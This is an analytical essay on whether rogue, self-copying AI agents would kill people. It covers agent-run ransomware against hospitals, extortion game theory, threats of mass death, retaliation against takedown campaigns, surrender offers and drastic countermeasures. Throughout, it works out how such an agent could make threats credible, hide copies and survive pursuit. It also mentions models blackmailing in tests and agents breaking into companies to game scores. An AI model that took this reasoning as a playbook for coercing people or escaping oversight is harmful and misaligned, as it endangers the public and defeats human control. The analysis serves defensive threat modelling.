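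WannaCry, a self-spreading piece of ransomware, infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service in May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) reported that infected hospitals had about 6% fewer admissions a day but no difference in mortality. A later analysis, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, linked the attack's impact to higher hospital mortality that year. But hospitals that hadn't updated their computers might also have had other problems, so the link doesn't prove that WannaCry killed anyone.

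Attacks on utilities may be more dangerous than attacks on hospitals because they can kill people at home as well as in hospital. When a winter storm caused widespread blackouts in Texas in February 2021, the state's health department counted 246 deaths, most of them from the cold. A criminal who caused a blackout of that size in bad weather could kill hundreds of people within days.

A disaster on this scale would be obvious, unlike a few extra deaths at each of 500 hospitals, so rogue AIs trying to avoid detection would have a reason not to cause one. It would be more likely to happen by mistake, for example if an agent disabled a piece of software without realising how many hospitals depended on it.

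### Attacks run by AI agents

As of early December 2026, no death seems to have been publicly linked to an attack run by an AI agent. But criminals have begun using agents for attacks. In July the security company Sysdig described an attack called JadePuffer. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) presented it as the first attack planned and carried out entirely by an AI agent.

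That was an exaggeration. Dmytro Syzov explains in *The first autonomous AI ransomware attack needed human control* (2026, in Ukrainian) that a person had set up the operation, supplied stolen login details and chosen the victim. The agent did the technical work, encrypting more than 1,300 configuration records and writing the ransom note. When one login failed, it fixed the problem in 31 seconds.

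*Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the agent also lost the data it had encrypted. This kind of incompetence could harm patients more than greed would. The attackers in Düsseldorf gave the hospital its key as soon as they learned of their mistake, but an agent that had lost the key or the data couldn't undo the damage this way, even if it wanted to.

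Criminals use AI in less dramatic ways much more often. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,200 computing and security professionals by the security firm Semperis. Of the ransomware victims among them, 84% said the attackers had used AI. The figure may be too high, because victims can't always tell whether attackers used AI and Semperis sells protection against such attacks. Even if it is much too high, attackers using AI may already have contributed to a death that nobody has traced to them.

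### Would agents avoid hospitals or seek them out?

John Riggi, a security adviser at the American Hospital Association, says that gangs choose hospitals deliberately because a threat to patients puts more pressure on the victim to pay. The hospitals they hit have average revenue of $361 million a year, compared with $222 million at other hospitals. That fits deliberate targeting, but larger hospitals also have more staff and computers through which an attacker could get in.

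Hospital ransoms are less attractive to attackers than this suggests. Comparitech found that the average demand on care providers fell from $3.9 million in 2024 to $615,000 in 2025, when the average across all industries was $1.04 million. To bring in the same expected income, a hospital would have to pay about 1.7 times as often as the average victim. Only two health care organisations confirmed paying in 2025, while 16 confirmed refusing, though those that pay have good reason not to disclose it.

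An agent that tracked its earnings might therefore find hospitals no more profitable to attack than law firms or factories. Even a small fear of the police would then be enough to make it avoid hospitals. If hospitals did pay more often, the same agent would learn to prefer them, since the extra deaths would do it almost no harm.

Human criminals haven't clearly moved toward or away from attacking care providers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare ransomware attacks shift from hospitals to vendors* (2025) reported that attacks on American care providers fell by 8% in the first nine months of 2025, while attacks on companies that serve them rose by 51%. But attacks on providers worldwide jumped in the last three months of the year, and the year's total was slightly higher than in 2024.

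Avoiding hospitals wouldn't prevent all the deaths. Synnovis was a testing company, and the attackers in Düsseldorf thought they were extorting a university. To avoid killing patients, an agent would have to find out what each computer was for before locking it, which takes time it could spend on another victim.

Rogue AI agents could also leave a hospital's computers running and demand money for not publishing stolen files. Only 44% of the ransomware attacks on American health care from 2016 to 2021 disrupted care, according to the University of Minnesota's *Research Brief*. If theft alone paid as well as shutting a hospital down, agents might choose it because it draws less attention, in which case far fewer patients would die.

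## Could agents profit from threatening mass death?

An agent that threatens to kill thousands of people usually wants something in exchange for not doing it. If the target yields, nobody dies, and the agent gains money, computing power or an end to pursuit. So an agent that would gain nothing and lose a lot by killing people could still have a motive to threaten to. It would also have a motive to acquire the means to kill, because it is easier to convince a target that a threat is real when it is.

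In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional offshoot of *AI 2027*, a terrorist group uses AI agents to develop a disease, planning to hold millions of people to ransom. Humans direct the agents in that story, but a rogue agent could make such a threat for its own benefit. In laboratory tests, models have blackmailed a fictional executive, though only by threatening to reveal his affair.

Money is the easiest thing for an agent to demand, because a government could later cut off any computing power it supplied, or promise to stop hunting the agent and secretly carry on.

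### Why would anyone believe the threat?

Much of the modern theory of threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) starts from the fact that a threatener usually doesn't want to carry out its threat. Once the target has refused, killing people brings in no money and intensifies the search for the agents. A target that understands this may ignore the threat. The threatener therefore gains by committing itself so that it would have to go ahead. If the target believes in this commitment, it yields and the threatener never has to act.

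A threatener can make its threat credible by staking its reputation on going ahead, or by handing the decision to someone who is paid for going ahead. It can also give up the power to stop, like a driver who speeds up until only the other driver can prevent a crash. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, adds that a threatener can put up something it would forfeit by backing down, appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Hitler was. AI agents might find it easy to appear irrational, since some of the agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 did so to get a better test score.

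Schelling also points out that a threat, unlike a promise, has to be carried out only if it fails. If the target yields, an agent that threatened 10,000 deaths may end up no worse off than one that threatened ten. The agent therefore has little reason to make the smaller threat, except that people may find the larger one harder to believe.

### What would a target pay?

Let q be the chance that the threat is real and the agent would carry it out, L the loss if it did, and D the demand. Yielding looks worthwhile if

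q × L > D

Suppose the threat is to kill 1,000 people. At $10 million a life, close to the figures that American regulators use, the loss L would be $10 billion. If the chance q that the threat is real is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss, q × L, is $10 million. The target would seem to do better by paying any smaller demand, even though the threat is almost certainly empty.

This test assumes that payment ends the danger and has no other effects. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a game-theoretic analysis, points out that giving in can cost far more than the sum demanded, because it encourages others to make threats. Suppose that paying only halves the risk and attracts four more demands of the same size, which the target also pays. The target would then spend 5D to reduce its expected loss by $5 million, so it should pay at most $1 million per demand.

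The target could also spend the $10 million searching for the agent. If the search cut the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000, it would do more than a payment that halved the risk, and it would discourage other extortionists.

### Deaths that nobody chose

If a man in a rowing boat says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, nobody will believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, the companion has reason to worry, because it might capsize even if he doesn't want it to. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance. His purest example is a box containing a roulette wheel that could start a nuclear war on any day until the other side gives in. The owner can't stop it, so the other side doesn't need to believe that the owner would choose war for the threat to work.

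The chance of an attack can be very small. A target that would lose $10 billion in a disaster has reason to pay $10 million if refusing carries slightly more than a 0.1% chance of that disaster. Schelling shows that a small chance also suits the threatener, because some targets will refuse whatever happens. Suppose a fifth of targets would refuse, and that attacking would get the lineage destroyed, when it values its future at $100 million. If it were certain to carry out its threat, it would gain an average of $8 million per threat from targets that paid but lose an average of $20 million from attacking those that refused, so the threat would be unprofitable. If the chance of attacking after a refusal were just over 0.1%, the average loss would fall to about $20,000, and the threat would be profitable.

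An agent that wants to force a target to do something, such as pay, often has to create the danger before the target answers. If the agent creates a 1% weekly risk of mass death and the target takes ten weeks to decide, the chance of mass death is nearly 10%. In twenty such standoffs, about two would end in mass death, even if every agent wanted only money and every target would eventually have paid.

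Hospital ransomware already works roughly like this. Each day the computers stay locked carries some chance that a patient will die, even though the attackers never decide to kill anyone.

A bomb at Harvey's Casino in Nevada nearly killed people in a similar way. In August 1980, John Birges left 1,000 pounds of dynamite there and demanded $3 million. The physicist Cameron Reed recounts that an attempt to disarm the bomb set it off. Nobody was hurt because the authorities had evacuated the building. Birges never collected the money.

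People's temperaments add to the uncertainty. McDermott, writing about nuclear crises, stresses how much people differ in self-control and risk tolerance. Copies of an agent could also differ if they have different memories, so the agent might not know what they would do.

### How bluffers could push a capable agent to kill

Sending a threat takes almost no effort, so most threats of mass death are bluffs. In May 1974, someone sent the FBI a letter demanding $200,000 and threatening to set off a nuclear bomb in Boston, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A History of NEST* (2009). The search went badly, with scientists and their equipment arriving at different airports (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). The threat was a hoax, but it led the government to set up a permanent team to look for nuclear weapons.

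Reed counts about 350 nuclear extortion threats in the United States since 1970, virtually all of them hoaxes. Responding to every one would have cost too much, so the government began assessing whether each threat was credible. Time's *Nuclear Ninjas* reported that the government's team had by then evaluated 110 threats and mobilised for only about 30. According to the National Security Archive, a specialist in the psychology of language helped assess a 1979 threat in North Carolina. The extortionist in that case had taken uranium from his workplace, but it was too weakly enriched for a bomb.

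A record of 350 threats without a nuclear explosion doesn't prove that the next one is safe to ignore. If 1 threat in 117 led to an explosion, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 350. At those odds, the target's simple test would justify paying $85 million.

Rogue agents could send far more threats than human hoaxers have. Suppose 1,000 agents threaten the same $10 billion loss, and only one of them could and would cause it. A target that paid each of them $10 million would spend $10 billion, as much as the attack would cost. If these payments attracted another 9,000 bluffers, the chance that any given threat was real would fall to 1 in 10,000, and it would not be worth paying any one agent more than $1 million. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a large number of threats also makes it more attractive to refuse them all.

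A real threat can also attract impostors. When militants held Western hostages in Lebanon in the 1980s, con men claimed to be in touch with the kidnappers, and two of them got a down payment from the Church of England, according to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018).

An agent that really could kill a thousand people can't expect more than $1 million if its threat is one of 10,000. If it could convince the target that there was a 1 in 10 chance of an attack, it could demand up to $1 billion. A harmless demonstration might be enough, but a small attack could be more convincing. Schelling observes that a threatener can split a large threat into a series of smaller ones and carry out the first few as a lesson. Bluffers who would never hurt anyone could therefore give a capable agent a reason to kill some people. This seems the most likely way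 for an agent that wants only money to kill on purpose.

Better screening would reduce this temptation, because an agent could show it was serious without hurting anyone. But screening would also make real threats more profitable by distinguishing them from bluffs.

### Getting paid and getting away

Proving a threat can make the attack less likely to succeed. Schelling notes that a country may have to reveal how a weapon works to convince an enemy that it has one, and that this helps the enemy prepare a defence. Investigators could likewise study an agent's demonstration and fix the weakness it exploited. If they halved the chance that the full attack would succeed, they would also halve the amount worth paying the agent.

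The agent then has to convince the target that paying will end the matter. Schelling compares this to a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but can't make the prisoner's promise of silence binding. Ransomware gangs have a similar problem when they offer to delete stolen files. In February 2024 police raided the LockBit gang and found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) says that many advisers had trusted LockBit to keep its word because its income seemed to depend on doing so. In June 2026 the software company Klue reportedly paid a gang called Icarus to delete its customers' data, but a second gang turned out to have samples of it.

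Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) explains that a victim who buys a decryption key can check that it works, but nobody can prove that a thief has deleted every copy of a file. A rogue agent's promise not to attack would be just as hard to check. The agent that took the money might keep its promise while a copy with the same abilities attacked anyway. If a victim would pay up to $10 million to prevent an attack, and five copies were equally likely to carry it out, a payment that satisfied only one of them would be worth at most $2 million.

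Separate extortionists create the same difficulty. After the United States paid $1 million in the 1790s to free ships and crews that pirates from Algiers had captured, pirates from Tripoli demanded their own payment. War on the Rocks quotes a writer who concluded that "no payment was ever final" with the Barbary powers.

If the target refuses, the agent has gained nothing, and defenders now know about it. Carrying out the attack would then bring almost no gain (G in the earlier test, G > Δp × V), because the money is no longer on offer. The agent could still benefit if the attack frightened later targets into paying. But it would have to prove to them that it was responsible, and that proof could also help investigators.

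Even an unfulfilled threat could lead defenders to search for the agent that made it. Suppose an agent that values its future at $1 million demands $10 million and has a 1% chance of getting it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the threat is worthwhile only if it raises the agent's risk of destruction by less than 10 percentage points. The agent would earn nothing unless defenders took the threat seriously, and in that case its risk would probably rise by much more.

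The result changes if targets pay more often. About 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, according to an estimate by the research company Chainalysis reported in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. At that rate, the agent's expected payment would be $2.8 million. The threat would then be worthwhile even if the agent were certain to be destroyed for making it, as long as its copies inherited the money.

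### What an agent has that a kidnapper lacks

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare may be that victims can retaliate, for example through the courts. Victims can't retaliate against an agent they can't identify. A rogue agent has no home address and no hostage to hide, and it could send each threat under a new name.

However, an unknown extortionist has no record of keeping its promises. Veeam found that individuals and very small groups accounted for 17% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. They often have little history, and Veeam's advisers find them harder to predict than established gangs. An agent could sign all its messages with one cryptographic key, which would link it to its past promises without revealing its location. But any copy of the agent that had the key could break a promise in its name.

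Agents can also wait longer than a kidnapper, who has to feed and guard a hostage. An agent that costs $168 a week to run can wait for months while the public demands that officials do something. But waiting gives searchers more time. If they have a 10% chance of finding and removing the agent each week, they have a 65% chance of doing so within ten weeks.

An agent's most unusual advantage would be the ability to commit itself through code. It might leave the decision to a simple program that carries out the attack unless it receives payment, then give up its power to stop that program. This version of Schelling's box would solve the problem that the agent has no reason to attack once its demand is refused, because the agent would no longer have a choice.

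But the target would have to believe the program existed. Showing someone the code doesn't prove that it is running anywhere or that the agent has no hidden way to stop it, and more convincing evidence might help defenders disable it. A language model's own promise to carry out the threat would be weak evidence, since what it does depends on what it reads next. A program that nobody could stop would also carry out the threat if a payment arrived late or a bug kept the program from detecting it.

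A threatener might not benefit even if it could prove that it would carry out its threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents that can read each other's source code. The threatener has no reason to make a threat if the target's code shows that it will never yield, but the target has a reason to yield if the threatener's code shows that it will always attack after a refusal. The paper finds no obvious winner. It also reports an argument that being the worse predictor can be an advantage. An agent that predicted people well might see that they would never yield and leave them alone, while people who couldn't predict the agent would not be swayed by its commitments.

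### Does refusing to pay deter extortion?

The American policy of refusing concessions to hostage-takers dates from a 1973 hostage crisis in Sudan, in which terrorists murdered two US diplomats after the government refused to give in. Brian Jenkins, who has studied the question at the research institute RAND since the 1970s, found little historical evidence that this policy reduces kidnappings. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) also found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Kidnappers had seized 225 Americans since 2001, compared with 143 citizens of France, whose government reportedly pays. But these totals don't account for how many people from each country were in dangerous places.

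In a statistical study that Jenkins summarises, Brandt, George and Sandler reached a different conclusion. They estimated that concessions to kidnappers between 2001 and 2013 encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings. Jenkins considers the findings robust but wants a closer look at other possible explanations, such as where the kidnappers were operating.

Refusal also seems to endanger hostages. New America found that among hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 25% of Americans.

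Many kidnappers take whoever is within reach. Some don't know about a government's policy of refusing to pay ransoms or don't believe it, and others want publicity more than money. A rogue agent that wanted only money could research its targets before threatening them, so refusal might deter it better than it deters kidnappers.

An agent might also respond to a refusal by choosing another target. When Argentina's government refused to negotiate with guerrillas in the early 1970s, the guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Italy and Colombia banned ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups reduces kidnapping more than anything else.

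A government also has to keep to its policy under pressure. In the 1980s the United States secretly sold arms to Iran to help free hostages in Lebanon. An agent could reasonably doubt that a government willing to do that for a handful of hostages would let thousands of people die rather than give in.

Ransomware is a closer comparison, and it offers little evidence that refusing to pay is enough to stop extortion. The Record reports that a smaller share of victims paid in 2025 than in any earlier year Chainalysis had recorded, yet the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50%. The gangs' total income was about $820 million, nearly the same as the first estimate for 2024, so income per claimed attack fell by about a third. The gangs seem to have made up for this with more attacks, which are cheap to attempt. By early 2026, access to a victim's network cost an average of $439.

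Nobody knows exactly how many ransomware victims refuse to pay. Only 19% of victims in Veeam's cases paid in the second quarter of 2026, but they had professional help. Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims paid when attackers had encrypted their data. Among state and local governments, 72% paid, the highest share of any sector.

Preparing to carry out a threat of mass death would take much more time and money than preparing a ransomware attack, so a target's refusal to comply should discourage capable agents more than it discourages ransomware gangs. It would do little to discourage bluffers, who lose almost nothing when a target ignores them.

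### When weak AIs want people to back down

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, includes threats among the main reasons that AIs seizing control from humanity might kill people on a huge scale. A very powerful AI could easily protect itself from people, so it would gain almost nothing by killing them. A weaker AI might make threats, and carry them out, to get people to back down.

In a long conflict, unlike after a single ransom demand, an AI has a reason to carry out its threat when people refuse, because doing so makes its next threat more believable. To profit from such threats, the AI would have to be able to kill large numbers of people and survive the response, but still need human cooperation to get what it wanted.

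A rogue agent that wanted only money would rarely need to threaten mass death. An agent capable of killing thousands could probably earn plenty from fraud, with much less risk. Threats are more useful for getting things that money can't buy, such as an end to a campaign to delete the agent and all its copies.

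## Would a campaign to eradicate the agents provoke retaliation?

Fear of defenders restrains a rogue agent only while it has something to lose. A takedown campaign, in which defenders coordinate to remove rogue agents from the machines and accounts they use, could weaken that restraint. If an agent expects to disappear within a week whatever it does, defenders have little left to threaten it with.

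### When fear stops working

In the test G > Δp × V, Δp is only the chance of destruction that the harmful act adds. An agent that already faces a 90% chance of destruction can raise it by at most 10 percentage points, and one that faces a 99% chance can raise it by at most one point. If the agent values its survival at $1 million, the provocation cost of even the worst massacre is at most $100,000 in the first case and $10,000 in the second. For an agent that would otherwise face a 5% chance of destruction, the cost could be as high as $950,000.

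An agent facing certain destruction has nothing to lose, so any gain would justify an attack, but there still has to be a gain. If the agent wants only to survive, the deaths of strangers don't benefit it in themselves, so certain destruction alone doesn't give it a reason to kill them.

The calculation also changes if the agent cares about its copies. Suppose a lineage has 1,000 copies and a campaign has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. About ten copies should survive, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. If a massacre made defenders search harder, so that they had a 99.9% chance of finding each copy, the chance that none survived would rise to 37%. Even a copy that is almost certain to be found could therefore have a strong reason not to provoke anyone. But the copies might share a flaw that exposed them all at once, in which case the lineage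 would have much less to protect.

### What could an attack gain?

The most obvious gain from retaliating would be to disable the organisations pursuing the agents. In the earlier example, the population makes new copies at 10% a day. Suppose ten equally effective organisations together remove 12% a day. If the agents disable one, removals fall to 10.8% and the population still shrinks. If they disable two, removals fall to 9.6% and it grows again. But if the attack made the other eight work 20% harder, removals would rise to about 11.5%, and the population would shrink again.

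An agent that wanted to disable its pursuers would attack their computers, or possibly their staff. Other people might die as a side effect, for example if the attack disabled a cloud provider that hospitals also used. Killing civilians on purpose would make sense mainly as a distraction. Aum Shinrikyo tried this in 1995, releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway to divert police from an expected raid, but police raided the group two days later.

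Civilian deaths would be more useful for making the pursuers stop. Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel used violence this way to stop Colombia from extraditing drug traffickers to the United States. In November 1989 the cartel bombed an airliner, killing all 107 people on board. In 1991 a new constitution banned extradition, and Escobar surrendered to a prison built to his liking. The violence probably contributed to the ban, although the cartel also bribed and kidnapped people.

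A rogue agent would find it harder to get such a deal. Colombia's government could end extradition, but many companies and governments might be hunting the agent, and it would need all of them to stop. It would also have to survive long enough to benefit.

An agent that had already threatened mass death might carry out the threat, even against civilians, so that people would believe threats from its surviving copies. This use of commitment follows from Schelling's account of threats. But carrying out the threat would gain the agent nothing if no copies survived, or if the survivors couldn't show that they belonged to the same lineage.

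A takedown can also remove the means of carrying out a threat. After the police raid on LockBit in February 2024, the gang opened a new website and threatened to publish data stolen from Fulton County, Georgia, unless it received a ransom by 29 February. The county didn't pay, and LockBit deleted the county's entry from the site without publishing anything. Experts quoted by Krebs on Security (2024) thought the gang was bluffing because the police had probably taken the data.

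A desperate agent might also gamble. In 1994, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke used the phrase "gambling for resurrection" to describe a leader who continues a losing war because defeat would end his rule anyway. A worse defeat would leave him little worse off, while a lucky turn might save him. Similarly, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of surviving if it hides and a 3% chance if it causes a crisis that interrupts the hunt. Attacking lowers its risk of destruction, so Δp is negative and the agent should attack under the test even if G is zero. If hiding instead offered a 5% chance of survival, the agent should hide. A crisis large enough to interrupt a worldwide hunt would almost certainly kill civilians.

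Finally, an agent might attack out of spite. An agent that cares only about survival gains nothing from revenge, but a language-model agent could have a vengeful persona. A spiteful agent could attack anyone it associated with its pursuers, including the public. It might attack even if convinced that fighting was useless, because its attack wouldn't have to achieve anything.

Of these gains, forcing defenders to stop and gambling on a crisis seem the most dangerous for civilians, because either could give an agent a reason to harm many people even if it does not hate them.

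### Why hiding usually beats fighting

Unlike a person surrounded by police, an AI agent can leave a copy of itself in another country. It can also move to another machine or stop running until the search ends. None of these options requires an attack, and an attack would reveal to defenders that the agent was still active.

The Emotet malware shows how well hiding can work. After the 2021 takedown, police used Emotet's own network to remove it from infected computers, but by November it was spreading again with help from another criminal network. The takedown led to no known lethal reprisal. Emotet's operators had lost a great deal, but they could rebuild, and killing people wouldn't have helped them do that.

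Emotet was malware run by people, who could go to prison for murder, so their restraint is only indirect evidence about autonomous agents. But their main reason for restraint, that rebuilding was easier than fighting, would apply to any agent with surviving copies.

It would apply less to an agent that couldn't easily move, because it ran on a very large model or rented one from a company. It would also apply less to an agent that had a goal with a deadline or didn't care what happened to its copies. Such agents would be closer to the cornered human, though those that couldn't easily move would also be easier to switch off.

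In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that a catastrophically dangerous AI able to copy itself and adapt could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down once someone released it. This difficulty is bad for defenders, but it makes desperate retaliation less likely, because agents have less reason to believe they are doomed when their population is hard to eradicate.

### BlackCat and the hospitals

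The best-known case of a criminal group becoming more dangerous after a takedown is BlackCat, also called ALPHV. This ransomware gang recruited from DarkSide and its apparent successor, BlackMatter, and like DarkSide it worked through affiliates. By December 2023 it had attacked more than 1,000 organisations.

On 19 December the FBI revealed that it had infiltrated the BlackCat gang. It seized the gang's website and offered more than 500 victims a decryption tool. The Justice Department said the tool had already saved some of them from ransom demands totalling about $68 million. But the gang still had the keys to its web address, so it briefly took back the site that day and posted a reply, quoted by Krebs on Security (2023): "You can now block hospitals, nuclear power plants, anything, anywhere." The only rule it kept was its ban on attacking targets in Russia and neighbouring countries.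 It also raised its affiliates' share of ransoms from the usual 60% to 80% up to 90%.

Two months later an attacker using BlackCat's ransomware hit Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers. The chief executive of its parent company told the Senate that criminals entered Change Healthcare's systems on 12 February 2024 and encrypted them on 21 February (Witty (2024), in *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). The company disconnected its data centres to keep the attack from spreading, which disrupted services across the country. By 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used the system could process claims again.

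AHA (2024) surveyed about 1,000 hospitals in early March, and 74% reported effects on direct patient care. That doesn't show how many patients suffered serious harm, and there seems to be no reliable count of deaths.

Witty decided to pay a ransom. On 1 March, about $22 million arrived at an address that researchers had linked to BlackCat. Two days later, an affiliate complained that the gang had kept all the money and that he still had the stolen data. BlackCat then shut down, blaming "the feds" and displaying what looked like a copy of the FBI's old seizure notice. Security researchers concluded that its leaders were robbing their affiliates.

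### Did the takedown cause the attack?

The sequence looks like retaliation, and BlackCat said it was changing its rules because of what the FBI had done. In a joint advisory, the FBI, CISA and HHS (2024) reported that health care was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims whose data the gang had leaked since mid-December, which they thought was probably a response to the administrator's post.

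But BlackCat had already attacked health facilities before the takedown, as the Justice Department noted when announcing it. Attacks on health care by all gangs also nearly doubled in 2023, according to *Ransomware Attacks Surge in 2023; Attacks on Healthcare Sector Nearly Double* (2024), from the U.S. Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most of that rise must have come before the FBI acted. Seventy victims are also too few to show much unless we know how often BlackCat attacked health care before the takedown.

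Greed can also explain most of what the gang did. Its affiliates had reason to leave after learning that the FBI had been inside its network, so the gang gave them reasons to stay by raising their commissions and forbidding fewer targets. The affiliate who attacked Change Healthcare expected most of a $22 million ransom, which was enough of a motive without a desire for revenge.

The FBI's takedown therefore probably caused the rule change, and may have caused some additional attacks on hospitals. The evidence that it caused the attack on Change Healthcare is much weaker, and there is no sign that anyone in the gang wanted patients to die.

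The change in the rules still fits the test. The HIPAA Journal, which covers American health care privacy, reported that some gangs had treated health care as off limits because attacking it brought bad publicity and attention from the police. BlackCat already had the FBI's full attention, so sparing hospitals no longer gained it much. Its leaders may also have expected the business to end soon, which would have lowered V. That would explain why they ruined their reputation by cheating an affiliate.

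Closing BlackCat didn't end attacks on hospitals. Former affiliates joined other gangs, including RansomHub, and gangs claimed 13% more health care victims in 2024 than in 2023, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Ransomware Groups Claim 13% More Healthcare Victims in 2024*. But takedowns seem to have helped. ODNI's *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* credited police disruptions with limiting that year's overall rise in ransomware attacks.

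### What crackdowns did to drug cartels

Studies of drug wars offer better evidence about what causes retaliation, because governments have tried different kinds of crackdown. In *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017), the political scientist Benjamin Lessing compared Colombia, Mexico and Brazil. He found that crackdowns that targeted traffickers regardless of how they behaved tended to make them fight the state, while crackdowns that punished violent traffickers more harshly tended to reduce the violence.

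The same reasoning applies to drug traffickers as to rogue agents. A trafficker has to decide whether to fight the police or to hide from them and bribe them. If soldiers will come for him whether or not he shoots at them, he loses little by shooting. If they come mainly for traffickers who shoot, he has a reason to stop, and he can still sell drugs.

Mexico's government began an all-out campaign against the cartels in December 2006, and the cartels' attacks on police and soldiers increased. Police in Rio de Janeiro had fought traffickers in the city's poor neighbourhoods for decades. From 2008, they announced in advance which neighbourhoods they would occupy, and they put ending the traffickers' armed control ahead of stopping drug sales. Gun battles became much less common for several years, until the programme broke down.

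Governments chose when and where to use these policies, so other differences between the places might explain part of the pattern. Rogue agents also have less reason to fight than cartels do, even under an indiscriminate crackdown, because cartels have territory to defend and software can usually leave. But the finding supports the idea that how differently a campaign treats violent and peaceful offenders matters more than how severe it is overall.

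### Hunting the worst agents first

Suppose there are 10,000 rogue agents, 1,000 of which do serious harm, and defenders can remove 500 a week. If defenders choose at random, every agent faces a 5% weekly risk of removal, and turning harmful doesn't increase it. If they remove only harmful agents, each of those faces a 50% risk in the first week and the rest face none. Targeting harmful agents therefore raises Δp from zero to 50 percentage points with the same number of removals. The earlier parasite model also suggested that removing agents at random would favour the more harmful ones.

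This works only if defenders know which agents did the harm and the agents know which actions will make defenders pursue them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants advised an imaginary US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need that emerged was working out who was responsible. If defenders often blamed the wrong agents, agents would gain little protection by behaving well.

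A more serious objection is that sparing less harmful agents lets them multiply. A lineage growing 2% a day would be about 1,400 times larger after a year if it didn't run out of machines or money. A larger population would contain more agents that might later turn destructive, and some might already be waiting for a chance to attack.

Defenders could try to shrink the whole population while removing harmful agents faster than less harmful ones. If agents make new copies at 10% a day, removing 11% of the less harmful ones each day would halve their number in about ten weeks. But each of those agents could expect to last only about nine days, so it would have little future to protect. Removing less than 10% a day would leave them more reason for restraint, but their population would grow.

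No policy fully avoids this trade-off. The best compromise may be to target the most harmful agents first and the others later. An agent that expects defenders to come for it in a year would still risk losing that year by provoking them sooner. Barnett observes that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being close to able to cause large-scale harm. Defenders could probably leave those until later, but not agents that seemed close to being able to kill many people, even if those agents had behaved well so far.

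### Could an agent surrender?

An agent would have more to lose by attacking if it could surrender and keep something it valued. Defenders might offer to store its files instead of deleting them, or to let it run under supervision, if it revealed where its copies were. Storing an agent costs far less than hunting it.

The agent would need to believe the offer, and defenders would need to know that it had really surrendered. According to Barnett, verifying that someone has deleted every copy of a model's weights is an unsolved problem. An agent could hand over 99 copies and hide one. Defenders might reduce this risk by making the deal void if a copy reappeared, but they would have to distinguish a hidden copy from a new agent built on the same open-weight model.

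Agents that surrender could also keep operating or escape. Escobar ran his business from prison after he surrendered, and escaped in 1992 when the government tried to move him. A generous offer could encourage people to release more agents, if they expected those agents to get good terms later. But defenders could offer very little and still give the agents something better than certain deletion. An agent that values being stored at only $50,000 might forgo a small gain from revenge to avoid losing that.

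### Fast campaigns and slow ones

A campaign is most dangerous when agents learn that they are doomed long before defenders reach them. Suppose an agent needs ten days to prepare an attack. If defenders remove 12% of the remaining agents each day, about 28% will still be running after those ten days, compared with only 0.1% if defenders remove 50% a day. BlackCat had two months between the FBI's announcement and the attack on Change Healthcare.

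A fast campaign requires preparation, because defenders have to find most of the agents before they start removing any. *Personality Self-Replicators* urges hosting companies, model providers and financial services to plan their responses in advance, because they may be able to suppress a population before it spreads far but not after it has begun to adapt. An early campaign would also face fewer agents capable of serious retaliation.

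However, a surprise campaign leaves agents no time to surrender. Defenders could solve this problem by publishing their surrender terms in advance without saying when a campaign would begin. Agents would then know they could surrender, but wouldn't know by when they would need to have an attack ready.

### When the countermeasures could kill

If ordinary takedowns failed, governments might consider measures that could themselves cause mass casualties. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. It assumes a far more dangerous opponent than a population living on fraud and freelance work. The AI it considers has spread around the world, poses an imminent and catastrophic threat, and might be able to survive without people to maintain it.

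The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, possibly including those in large data centres. The pulses might do more damage to power grids, which people also depend on. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and respond with their own weapons.

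Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it would disrupt payments, public safety services, traffic control and industrial equipment. Vermeer doubts that the United States could do it alone, because the network has so many owners and alternative routes. A shutdown might slow the AI's spread, but it wouldn't remove the AI from the machines it already occupied, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

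The third option is to release specialised AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer considers these more promising, partly because defenders could give their programs whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could. But programs that could defeat it might need so much independence that people could lose control of them too.

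Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to work reliably, and that governments should put more effort into prevention and agreeing on responses beforehand. With a plan in place, countries could act together through local measures that would endanger fewer people, such as cutting power to particular data centres.

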